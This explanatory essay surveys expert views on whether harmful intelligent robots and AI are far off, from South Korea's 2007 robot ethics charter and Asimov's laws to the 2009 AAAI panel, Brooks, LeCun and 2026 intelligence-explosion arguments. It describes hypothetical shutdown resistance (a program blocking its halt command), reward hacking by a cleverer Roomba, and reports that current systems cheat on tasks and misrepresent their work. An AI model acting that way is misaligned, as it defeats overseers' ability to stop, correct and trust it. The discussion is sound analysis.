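# Do computer scientists think robots that could harm humans are still far off?

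## The claim and what its words mean

Robot ethics is the study of how people should design, use and treat robots, and of how robots should behave towards people. Many of the machines that worry people most do not exist yet. Specialists disagree about when these machines will exist, and so about whether anyone needs to write rules for them now.

One such disagreement reached the newspapers in March 2007, when South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced that it was drawing up a Robot Ethics Charter. Lovgren (2007) reported in *Robot Code of Ethics to Prevent Android Abuse, Protect Humans*, for National Geographic News, that the charter would set standards for the users and manufacturers of robots, as well as ethical standards to be programmed into the machines. A task force that included futurists and a science-fiction writer had started work the previous November. Its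 concerns were fairly practical and included keeping people in control of robots, protecting the data that robots collect, and making each machine identifiable and traceable.

The ministry started early because robots were "expected to develop strong intelligence" in the near future, a spokesman said. Cook's *South Korea to be leader in robot ethics* reprinted his statement with a sceptical "sic". According to McGee's *A Robot Code of Ethics*, the ministry wanted every home in the country to own a robot by some point between 2015 and 2020. Kim Dae-Won, the Myongji University professor who led the drafting team, expected people and robots to be living together "probably within 10 years", according to *S Korea on way to becoming full fledged robot producer*, an AFP report in Dawn.

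Two well-known robot builders were less enthusiastic. Mark Tilden, who designed the toy robot RoboSapien, told Lovgren that he applauded the Korean effort but feared it was too early to start from the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. In his experience, "giving robots morals is like teaching an ant to yodel". Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University, who helped create a lifelike female android, also thought it was too early to base robot ethics on Asimov's laws. He said that robots did not have human-level intelligence and were closer to the vehicles of the day.

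Lovgren's own summary was that robot researchers considered both Asimov's laws and the charter to be science fiction. The quotes from Tilden and Ishiguro don't go that far. Tilden objected to the starting point. Ishiguro asked who takes responsibility when a more intelligent vehicle has an accident, and said that the same question applies to robots. A court could face that question long before any machine thinks like a person. Both comments are narrower than a claim that dangerous robots were far off, so they don't show that the experts disagreed with the government about how near such robots were.

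### Asimov's laws

Asimov began writing robot stories in 1940 because he had tired of the stock plot in which a robot destroys its creator. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, quotes him as wanting robots that were "machines designed by engineers". A machine designed by engineers has safety features, and Asimov worked these out with his editor, John W. Campbell. They first appeared in print in the short story "Runaround" in 1942. Put briefly:

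1. A robot may not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless an order conflicts with the first law.
3. A robot must protect itself, as long as this does not conflict with the other two laws.

In the fiction, engineers build the laws into the robot's brain so deeply that it cannot break them, but the laws cause trouble anyway. A robot that can read minds, for instance, lies to people because the truth would hurt their feelings, which is a kind of harm.

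Asimov's laws began as a plot device and became the usual starting point for governments, partly because they spread so widely. Other science-fiction writers took them for granted, and Clarke cites an account in which Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov as a teenager. Murphy and Woods (2009), in *Beyond Asimov*, think films and books have made the laws so familiar that they now shape what people expect of a robot. The laws are also short, and Bartneck (2021), in *The Laws Of Robotics*, calls them "seductively simple". He reports that when machine ethics comes up, journalists and policymakers often reply that Asimov has already solved the problem. The Korean charter fits this pattern. *Robot Ethics Charter Due* (2007), in the Journal of Korean Electronics, predicted that the ministry would model the charter on Asimov's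 laws.

Roboticists have mostly ignored the laws. In about 2006, a robotics researcher in Memphis e-mailed a handful of colleagues to ask whether anyone could build the laws into future robots. *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, from the University of Memphis, prints five replies. Maja Matarić of the University of Southern California answered that the field did not take the laws seriously enough to put them in a textbook, although their general aim, safety around people, was a priority for any robot that deals with people. Doug Blank of Bryn Mawr College said that to obey the laws, a robot must first be able to recognize people, which most robots then could not do. He considered this easier than the other requirements, which were to understand "harm" and "intention" and to work out what would happen if the robot acted or did not act. James Kuffner of Carnegie Mellon asked how anyone would encode "come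 to harm" in a computer that deals only in logic and numbers. His colleague David Bourne thought a faithful application of the laws was "still a long way off", but added that a robot arm can reasonably check whether somebody is standing in the way before it makes a fast move.

Five replies from people whom one researcher had met or read are not a survey, but they do show that "not yet" referred to judgement, the missing ability to recognise harm in whatever form it takes. Bourne's arm needs only a sensor and an instruction to stop. By 2014 cars were detecting obstacles and braking on their own, and *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (2014) points out that nobody had claimed they needed Asimov's laws to do it.

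Programmers can even put the laws into software if the situation is simple enough. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a demonstration that used them as a test code, "despite their obvious shortcomings". When the robot predicts that a person is heading for a dangerous location, its planning software proposes points where it could cut across the person's path. A simulator estimates the outcome of each option, and a supervising program uses the laws to rank the options. Harm can simply mean that the person reaches a dangerous location in this limited setting, but programmers face Kuffner's question again in broader ones.

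### Three claims that sound like one

Someone who says harmful robots are far off may be making any of three claims, and each can be true while the others are false.

**Machines with human-level intelligence are far off.** Such a machine is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions differ, so a forecast of AGI means little unless its author defines the term. AGI is probably the nearest modern equivalent of the ministry's imprecise term "strong intelligence".

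The obvious example is a household humanoid. A humanoid is a robot built roughly in human shape, usually with two legs, arms and hands; an android like Ishiguro's is a humanoid that also looks like a person. A robot's shape doesn't show how intelligent it is. RoboSapien was a toy, and Clarke expected that many useful robots would be "anything but humanoid in form". But a humanoid that could replace a human helper would have to cook in a kitchen it had never seen and notice that a toddler had found the bleach. This would require a good part of what people mean by AGI, as well as capable hands. In 2007 the home robot that people could buy was a vacuum cleaner, and McGee called his own "a one-trick pony".

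**Machines that escape human control are far off.** Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a machine that acts against their wishes. Asimov's second law rules this out. Clarke reasons that a robot under that law would apparently have to obey an order not to resist being taken apart. A real system has no such law unless somebody finds a way to build one in.

A program with a long task may block the command that halts it if it has enough access to its own computer and selects whatever action makes finishing more likely, because halting would prevent it from finishing. It could do this without hating anyone, being self-aware, having a body, or matching people at most tasks. Such a program could therefore arrive before AGI. AGI could also arrive first and stay obedient, in which case a program that blocks its halt command would come later or never.

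Robots able to injure people have existed for decades, so the claim that they are far off is false. In *Robot Ethics*, an editorial in *Science*, Sawyer (2007) recalls that a robot accidentally killed a person in 1979, the first such death, and that a Michigan jury awarded the family $10 million. A factory arm is dangerous because it is heavy and fast. In *Pandora's box*, a comment on the Korean plan in *Industrial Robot*, Loughlin (2007) imagines a welding robot that goes wrong and injures a worker, and asks whether anyone would then jail the robot, which would not care.

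The word "autonomous" often blurs these claims together. A robot is autonomous to the extent that it acts without a human instruction at the moment of action. A bomb-disposal robot whose operator steers every movement is at the low end of the scale. A robot with guarded motion, which Murphy and Woods date to the 1960s, is slightly more autonomous because a person drives but the software blocks any move that would cause a collision. A robot vacuum cleaner runs on its own for an hour but has almost no intelligence. An intelligent robot, by contrast, has a body, senses its surroundings, decides for itself in many kinds of situation and acts physically. Machines with autonomy but little intelligence are common, and they can kill if they carry weapons.

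In 2006, the year before the announcement, South Korea unveiled a sentry robot with a machine gun, meant eventually to support the troops on its northern border. In the newspaper column *Minding The Machines*, Kerr (2007), a Canadian law professor, asked what the charter would say about such robots. Kim told AFP that military robots would need separate rules, so the charter left out an armed robot that already existed while anticipating household machines with an intelligence that nobody had yet built.

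### Rules for people and rules for machines

The second confusion in the 2007 dispute is about what a robot rule is. *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (Asaro, 2006) distinguishes the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. The Korean plan mixed all three. Kerr quotes the ministry as promising a guideline for producers and users "as well as the robots themselves". The robotics professor Jong-Hwan Kim also wanted protection for the machines. He argued in The Independent's *Bill of Rights for abused robots* that robots would have inner states such as motivation and emotion, and that people would have to treat them as they treat pets.

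The question of timing requires distinguishing rules that bind people from rules programmed into a robot. Kerr observed that even Asimov's laws are partly rules for people, since they really constrain those who build robots. Loughlin likewise concluded that responsibility rests with the people who build and program the machine. He thought engineers were "nowhere near" a robot that could consciously decide to follow a law, let alone break one, but held that the responsibility would stay with those people even if a conscious robot ever arrived. Aaron Sloman of the University of Birmingham, one of the five who replied to the Memphis e-mail, wrote that the designers of robots that are unlike humans have the same duties as the designers of nuclear power plants or giant dams.

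Murphy and Woods turned this into replacement laws. Their first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Their second requires a robot to respond to people as their roles warrant, so it might ignore a hacker and ask a stranger to have an order confirmed. Their third requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can smoothly hand over control to someone else. They also demand practical measures, such as a recorder like an aircraft's black box and a written safety plan.

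If AGI is far off, so is a robot that could obey a law requiring it to recognise harm in any situation. Manufacturers could still be required to fit a recorder now.

It is better to classify a rule by whether it presupposes an intelligent machine than by whether it applies to robots or people. A robot can be programmed to "stop if the satellite signal fails" without understanding anything. Jong-Hwan Kim's rule against abusing robots binds only people, yet it makes little sense until some robot has feelings to hurt. Most rules for builders and users, however, do not presuppose an intelligent machine.

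Even rules that could take effect immediately had critics in 2007. A student in Seoul told Reuters (*South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots*, 2007) that restraints written before advanced robots exist would slow their development. Min Young-Gi, a manager at the Korean manufacturers' association, told AFP that the industry needed practical guidelines more than a broad, non-binding declaration, though Min did not oppose a charter.

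Some computer scientists think intelligent robots that could harm people are still far off, and some of those conclude that ethics guidelines can wait. Others think such machines could come soon, possibly before anyone has finished writing rules for them. A third group, which presented its view at a public debate in London in 2007, holds that robots already harm people without being intelligent, and that the people who build and use them need rules regardless of whether or when AGI arrives.

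## The case that dangerous intelligent robots are far off

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked a group of prominent computer scientists to consider where their field might lead in the long run. Their panel probably came closer than anyone else to an official statement of the sceptical view. AAAI lists 25 members, including the chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University. Several members built robots. Sebastian Thrun had led the team whose driverless car won a race across the Mojave desert in 2005, and Manuela Veloso and Peter Stone worked on robots that play football. Other members included Andrew Ng, who later compared fear of killer robots to fear of overpopulation on Mars, and Oren Etzioni, who polled the society's fellows about superintelligence in 2016.

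AAAI asked the panel to examine fears about loss of control and to consider whether research guidelines, or policies constraining what autonomous systems do, would be worth having. The year before, South Korea's ministry had said yes to much the same question.

The panel's members talked by e-mail and phone for several months, and most then met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, explain that they chose Asilomar partly for its symbolism, because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. They add that the situations differed, because the biologists had faced a sudden new power to modify genes and had recently halted their own experiments, while AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own scientists openly called somewhat disappointing.

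The panel split into three subgroups. The first dealt with the pace of research and public fears about control. The second looked at nearer-term problems, such as privacy, programs that cannot explain their reasoning, the handover between automated reasoning and a human operator, and criminals or hostile governments using AI to write better malware. The third discussed ethics and law, including who is liable when an autonomous system does something damaging that nobody foresaw, and how machines that appear to care about people might affect their users.

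The panel was "overall skeptical" of the public's fears. It doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, the supposed process in which AI systems design better AI systems at a rising pace, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The subgroup recommended telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to shorter-term problems. But the panelists agreed that more research on understanding complex systems, and on establishing in advance what they might do, would be valuable for reducing surprises. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was.

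The members' expertise gives this verdict weight, but the interim report contains no dates, probabilities or record of a vote. It also recommends sharing the "rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" with the public but doesn't set that rationale out. The closest it comes to a reason is its remark about disappointing progress. *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012) reprints the text with two replies. In one, Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, noticed this and read the report as reflecting the field's frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. He warned that one might come fairly soon, and gave deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, as an example of promising work. Deep learning began to overtake rival methods in computer vision at about that time.

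Individual scientists have stated the missing reasons more fully than the panel did.

### Skill at one task is not general ability

Rodney Brooks directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he argued that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought people were confusing real progress in one part of AI with progress towards a machine that has intentions and understands the world.

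His example was a program that uses deep learning to pick out pictures of cats. It does not know that a cat is more like a dog than a salamander, and it can't explain how it recognises a cat or tell when its knowledge applies. Robots also lacked this kind of understanding. A Roomba can navigate rearranged furniture and avoid falling down steps, and when it detects dirt rattling in its suction system, it circles until the noise drops below a set level. But it has no concept of people and treats them as obstacles. Baxter, a factory robot made by Brooks's later company, stops and backs off when it bumps into someone, but it has no concept that the person in its way and the person who trained it are the same kind of thing.

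Brooks did not expect faster computers to close the gap. People had built winged aircraft for over a century before engineers could get one to land on a branch like a bird, which they did by working out the mathematics of stalling. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent decades writing common-sense knowledge as millions of logical sentences without producing a program with even a simple understanding of the world.

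Brooks later attributed the fear to a reasoning error, which he named in the title of *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). His 2017 article in MIT Technology Review, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, illustrates the error with a photo of people playing Frisbee. Someone who can say what the photo shows can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old can play. People assume that software which labels the photo correctly has the same background knowledge. In 2017 it had none, and Brooks wrote that such programs had "no chance" of answering these questions.

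Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, made a similar argument. In an essay quoted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he pointed out that programs could not pass a science test for nine-year-olds. After AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, he told GeekWire that the program was "nothing more than a fancy calculator" and did not even know it had won.

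These examples are out of date. Chatbots that accept images now answer questions like the ones about the Frisbee, and they have little trouble with primary-school science. One large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, can translate, write software and discuss a photograph, although nobody engineered it separately for each job. Brooks and Etzioni were right about the systems of their time, but wrong if they meant that narrow systems would stay narrow for a long time.

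A weaker version of the argument still holds, which is that a high test score doesn't show the same ability in a model as it would in a person. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that models which beat people at advanced mathematics sometimes fail elementary-school problems, and that rewording a question can turn a perfect answer into a wrong one. This is a good reason to distrust claims that human-level intelligence has arrived because a model passed some test, but it doesn't establish how many years away that intelligence is.

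Etzioni did something that sceptics rarely do, and listed in advance the signs that AGI was coming. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises his list. He compared the signs to canaries in a coal mine:

- programs that formulate their own learning problems
- fully self-driving cars
- AI doctors
- success at limited versions of the Turing test, such as puzzles in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to

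He left out the full Turing test, in which a machine passes for a person in conversation, because a pass would come too late to serve as a warning.

Language models now solve the pronoun puzzles, but the self-driving cars are harder to judge. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, cites an estimate that Waymo was running about 1,800 driverless taxis in five American cities in August 2025. But during a power cut in San Francisco that December, the cars repeatedly sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. The requests piled up, replies came late, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Whether a car that needs this kind of help counts as "fully" self-driving depends on how strictly one reads Etzioni's list.

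If these arguments are sound, they support the claim that AGI is far off, and that household robots able to replace a human helper are too. Only if a program needs general ability to get out of control do they also support the claim that loss of control is far off. The earlier example of a program that blocks its own halt command suggests that a program may not need general ability to do so.

### Intelligence does not bring a wish to harm

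Brooks also argued in 2014 that to be evil towards people, a machine would need to have intentions and to understand human goals well enough to outwit us. Deep learning, he said, supplies no intentions. Etzioni similarly objected that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". He thought a program was as likely to start pursuing its own purposes as a calculator was to start making its own calculations.

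Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, has emphasized this argument the most. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador say that intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them towards a goal, but that it doesn't supply the goal. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one, and among our primate ancestors intelligence helped individuals win dominance, so people tend to associate intelligence with dominance. AI systems never went through natural selection and have no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in.

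They point out that orangutans are very intelligent but mostly solitary, and that the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate in close groups with no clear hierarchy. They also cite office life, where the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest. LeCun later applied the same reasoning to machines more intelligent than any person. According to The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he argued that the whole debate about existential risk wrongly equates intelligence with dominance.

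Many of the people Brooks was answering don't think machines will hate us or crave power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff study how advanced AI could go wrong, praised Brooks for dispelling myths about the state of the art. But its *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) complained that the dispute had become an argument over what the word "AI" calls to mind, and had largely failed to address the actual claims of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading voice of concern about AI. Bostrom argues that a badly specified goal is enough to make an advanced AI dangerous, even if it has no malice.

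Suppose engineers who want clean floors build a much cleverer Roomba and reward it for the amount of dirt its suction sensor measures. The machine can earn its reward by cleaning, but it can earn more by emptying its bin onto the carpet and collecting the same dirt again. If it understands enough about its surroundings, it also has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, like the program that blocks its halt command, even without a survival instinct. Greater intelligence makes this worse because a more capable machine finds more ways to satisfy the goal as written without doing what its designers meant.

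Setting the goal is the hard part, so LeCun and Zador's premise that intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it doesn't help here. They credit Asimov with understanding that machines can be given safe goals, and they quote his first law, but the roboticists who answered the Memphis e-mail had explained that nobody knew how to write "harm" into a program. Etzioni had worked on this kind of problem. According to a forum post about his 2014 essay, *AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, he co-wrote a widely read paper on long-term AI safety in 1994.

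LeCun argues that competent engineers will deal with the danger. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a half-joking Facebook post in which he said a robot takeover would take "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes". He compared it to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off.

The disagreement is about whether controlling a very capable machine is like fitting brakes to a car. Brakes are a mature technology, and a machine that plans ahead, unlike a car, might anticipate that someone will switch it off. But engineers would meet this problem first in weaker machines, whose failures they could study and correct. The AAAI panel's request for research on verification suggests that in 2009 its members thought the necessary methods were unfinished, even though they did not expect a disaster.

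LeCun's argument is also more about control than time. It implies that people would keep control of intelligent machines even if the machines arrived next year, but it doesn't rule out the machines injuring people. LeCun and Zador expect that armed forces will "almost certainly" turn AI into weapons, and they allow that superintelligent robots might one day fight a third world war, though they insist that the robots would be under human command.

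LeCun has held this position since at least 2016, but Etzioni's emphasis has shifted. In GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*, based on a 2026 interview, he recalls being irritated that he had to carry out ChatGPT's instructions himself, and says that closing the gap between AI that talks and AI that acts defines the present moment. He may still think such agents have no purposes of their own. But people now build software to choose and take long series of actions, and the calculator comparison fits that software much less well than it fitted AlphaGo.

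### A record of broken promises

AI researchers have often promised more than they delivered. Brooks opened his 2017 essay with a news story's claim that robots would take half of all jobs within 10 to 20 years. The forecast seemed to include a drop in the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States from a million to 50,000. Brooks said that no robots were doing those jobs at the time.

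He then described seven errors that lead people to expect too much too soon. They overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. They treat future machines as magic, with no testable limits. They mistake performance for competence, and they are misled by words such as "learn", which mean something much narrower for a program than for a child. They assume that exponential growth will continue, and they imagine a clever machine in an otherwise unchanged world, as in a film. Finally, they forget how slowly new equipment spreads.

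The iPod is Brooks's example of the error of expecting exponential growth to continue. He used to show sponsors that the storage on a $400 iPod had doubled repeatedly, from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. At that rate, an iPod in 2017 would have held 160,000 gigabytes, but the top iPhone that year had 256. Growth had stopped because 160 gigabytes was already enough for anyone's music, so buyers had no reason to pay for more.

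Brooks, who had visited many factories, wrote that even new ones ran on a type of controller introduced in 1968, and that one big manufacturer aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years. This is strong evidence that household humanoids will spread slowly even after someone builds a good one. It is much weaker evidence about dangerous software, which could spread without new factory equipment. Brooks himself notes that deploying new code costs almost nothing and that some companies do it nearly every hour.

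In 2014 Brooks cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, many of which put it 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were made. He concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". That is a fair reason to discount another prediction of 20 years, but it applies equally to his own guess, in the same essay, that malevolent AI would most likely take centuries.

To his credit, Brooks has since made predictions that can be proved wrong. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions with dates, which he has promised to review every year until 2050. In the 2026 review he judged that they had held up well and had, if anything, been slightly too optimistic. He had expected the next big thing in AI to arrive between 2023 and 2027, and it did, but he admits he had "no idea it would be LLMs". He has been better at predicting how fast products reach customers than what researchers will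 invent. He also scores his own predictions, and sometimes has to decide whether an achievement such as Waymo's taxis counts as what he said would take longer.

Brooks's long-range dates have hardly moved. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in the summer of 2026, he still expects no robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050. This fits his 2014 view that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentions of a lizard within 30 years. The list stops at 2050, so in it he neither repeats nor withdraws his talk of centuries.

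### What current methods lack

The argument sceptics make most forcefully in 2026 is that LLMs, the leading method, cannot reach human-level intelligence, however much money companies spend on them. LeCun, the best-known advocate of this argument, does not think LLMs alone will reach that level.

Developers train an LLM mainly to predict the next word in a text. LeCun thinks an intelligent machine also needs a world model, an internal way to predict how its actions will affect its surroundings. A toddler who has pushed a few cups off a table can predict what will happen to the next one and choose whether to push it. Before moving, a robot with a good world model could compare several actions in this way, including some that nobody had shown it. LeCun doubts that a machine can learn to make such predictions well enough from text, and he favours systems that learn abstract descriptions of the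 world from richer data such as video. A description of the cup would include the fact that it is about to fall but leave out the pattern of light on its glaze, which is unpredictable and irrelevant to planning.

Others also think something is missing. In *Insights from the Frontier*, Kinas (2026) compared January 2026 interviews of LeCun, the heads of leading AI companies and others. The gaps they discussed included world models, learning that continues after training, long-term planning, and reliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions.

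Brooks agrees about the gap but doubts many of the proposed solutions. He calls it "wacky" to train a system to extract a world model from video games, since programmers already wrote one into the games' source code. He told Newsweek in *The Myth Buster* that LLMs produce plausible words without knowing what is true, and he also objects that they have no lasting memory that they update as they go. He thinks they will be useful once engineers constrain them with other software, and says that coding assistants have already made real progress this way. He does not expect machine learning to solve robots' problems with hands and touch soon.

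This argument is hard to turn into a date, because nobody knows how long the missing part will take to invent. In 2009 the missing part was a way to learn from raw images and text, and researchers developed it within a few years of the AAAI panel's report. LeCun is trying to build what he says is missing, so he presumably expects somebody to succeed. In 2016 he wrote that if there were any risk of an AI apocalypse, it would be a few decades away at the earliest, which is far sooner than Brooks's centuries.

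How much the gap matters also depends on where the machine works. LeCun's argument is strong for household robots, because one that cannot predict how a cup will fall is not going to replace a human carer. But a program that works inside a computer network deals with text and code, which LLMs already handle best, and it could get out of control without learning how physical objects behave.

Brooks also thinks that weak machines can be dangerous. He predicts that, up to 2036, walking humanoids will remain too unsafe for people to be near unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical systems. The emergency button on an industrial robot usually cuts the power to its motors, and a humanoid that needs its motors to balance may then fall on the person who pressed the button.

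## The case that they could come soon

Bart Selman co-chaired the 2009 panel that doubted there would be an intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from about five years later, he recalled that the panel wanted careful study of the field but saw "no high urgency for immediate action". The warnings had come from outside AI, and the panelists found them too alarmist. Selman reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds because progress appeared to be "accelerating dramatically".

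He did not say how many researchers he meant, so this is one well-placed scientist's impression. His explanation for the change is more useful, because anyone can check it against what machines could do.

### Machines begin to see

Selman's main reason was that machine perception had started to work after more than 50 years. During those decades, researchers had built programs that could search, plan and reason, assuming that each program would "somehow" receive a description of its surroundings. Such a program could work out how to clear a table if somebody typed in what was on it and where. But a robot in a kitchen had only a camera image, and the software of the time could not reliably turn that grid of coloured dots into "a cup, near the edge". Selman said that even Stanley, the car that won the 2005 desert race for Thrun's team, drove "blind". He presumably meant that its sensors measured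 the shape of the ground but its software didn't recognise what was there.

Deep learning supplied the missing description, because a neural network could label the objects in the camera image. A planning program could then use the labels to choose a series of movements, and the robot could take another image after each movement to check the result. Researchers already had the planning programs, so an advance in perception could speed up much of the field at once. Selman thought deep learning also addressed the symbol-grounding problem, in which a program can use the word "cup" correctly in its reasoning without anything linking the word to real cups.

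His example was RoboBrain, a project to build a shared store of knowledge for robots that help people at home. A robot learned to recognise from video what a person was doing and anticipate what they would do next. It then used existing planning methods to put together sequences of hundreds of actions.

In 2014, Brooks complained that a program using the same technology could pick out pictures of cats without knowing what a cat is. Both men could be right, because a robot can move a cup away from the edge of a table, or hurt someone, without understanding why people drink tea or what a person is.

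Few researchers saw the advance coming. The core ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, and many researchers moved on to other methods before these were available. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that some ability is decades away, but not much reason to believe predictions that it is close, since it may also take 30 years for computers to become powerful enough to use the next idea.

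Selman named two important unknowns, the deeper meaning of language and common sense. He illustrated them with one of Etzioni's pronoun puzzles, in which a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". Language models can now solve that puzzle. Selman did not list hands or touch, although a robot that can see a cup may still drop it.

He also found no agreement about what to do. The biologists of 1975 could reduce the danger by physically containing their experiments. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technology, such as face recognition, which already existed. He preferred to add safeguards to AI systems, such as a separate program that monitors the system as it runs.

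### From automated research to robots

The argument for an early date now depends less on robots than on AI systems that do research. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design better machines, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Ord (2026) quotes this passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and points out that Good assumed the process could repeat, with each AI creating the next.

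Part of robotics is also intellectual work, such as designing joints and motors, writing control software and training the neural networks that turn camera images into movements. If AI systems could do this work as well as people, a company could assign as many of them to it as its computers could run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes two later stages, a "technology explosion", in which AI speeds up research in other fields, and an "industrial explosion", in which automated factories and robots rapidly expand physical production.

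On this view, when such robots arrive depends largely on progress in software. Extrapolating from the last 20 years of robotics would give too late a date, because human researchers set the pace in those years. Brooks's evidence about slow factories still matters, because AI would speed up some parts of the job more than others.

Suppose a humanoid that could replace a human carer is 20 years away at the present pace, with ten years needed for design and programming and ten for building factories, making parts and testing robots in real homes. If AI made the design and programming ten times faster, that part would take one year and the whole job eleven. Getting the robot nine years sooner would be a big change, but if AI made everything ten times faster, the robot would arrive in two years.

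*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model in which two feedback loops could offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Advances in one field help research in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces a "singularity" within six years, meaning that growth heads towards infinity.

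No real economy can grow infinitely, so the simulation must become unrealistic before growth reaches that point. It still matters for the robot question because it suggests that the effects of automated software research could spread even if little of the rest of the economy were automated. The paper describes the simulation as simple, and with bottlenecks the result holds only if automation advances fast enough.

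### The September 2026 paper

More than 20 researchers address the software half of the argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026). They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They think one is possible and want governments to prepare urgently.

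The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the 2009 panel with Selman, also signed. The panel's report gave its members' overall view, so his signature doesn't prove that he changed his mind, but the two documents differ sharply. LeCun did not take part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

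Pachocki and Clark work for companies that are trying to automate AI research. They know more than outsiders about how that effort is going, but they also have a reason to think their companies' work is momentous. According to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), the signatories wrote in a personal capacity.

Their first evidence is the work AI already does inside these companies. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. These are the company's own figures, and AI could write most of the code without contributing most of the ideas.

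The best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. Some extrapolations suggest that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, but Chan and colleagues call these projections tentative. They add that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their own work. GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete, and systems that score well on benchmarks don't always make people more productive.

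Clark (2026) had already gone further on his own account in *Automating AI Research*, published in May. He wrote that he now believed AI would automate AI research from end to end, and called this a "reluctant view" because the implications were so large.

Automating research could have such a large effect because companies can copy software. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can do expert-level research for about what today's systems cost to run, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. The automated researchers would find ways to make AI more capable and cheaper to run, so the same computers could run more and better researchers, which would make further improvements.

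Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is roughly the number of times AI software's efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

| Value of *r* | What happens after full automation |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Ideas get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows, so progress fades |
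| Exactly 1 | The two effects cancel out, so progress continues at the same rate |
| Above 1 | The workforce grows fast enough to speed up progress, for as long as *r* stays above 1 |

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, based on historical data. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast within about 18 months, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

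Several obstacles could slow or prevent an explosion in AI capabilities. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and nobody knows whether those tests must grow in proportion to the largest AI models. If they must, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, no matter how skilled its designers are. Some research tasks may resist automation, and Chan and colleagues say that there is no good data on which ones.

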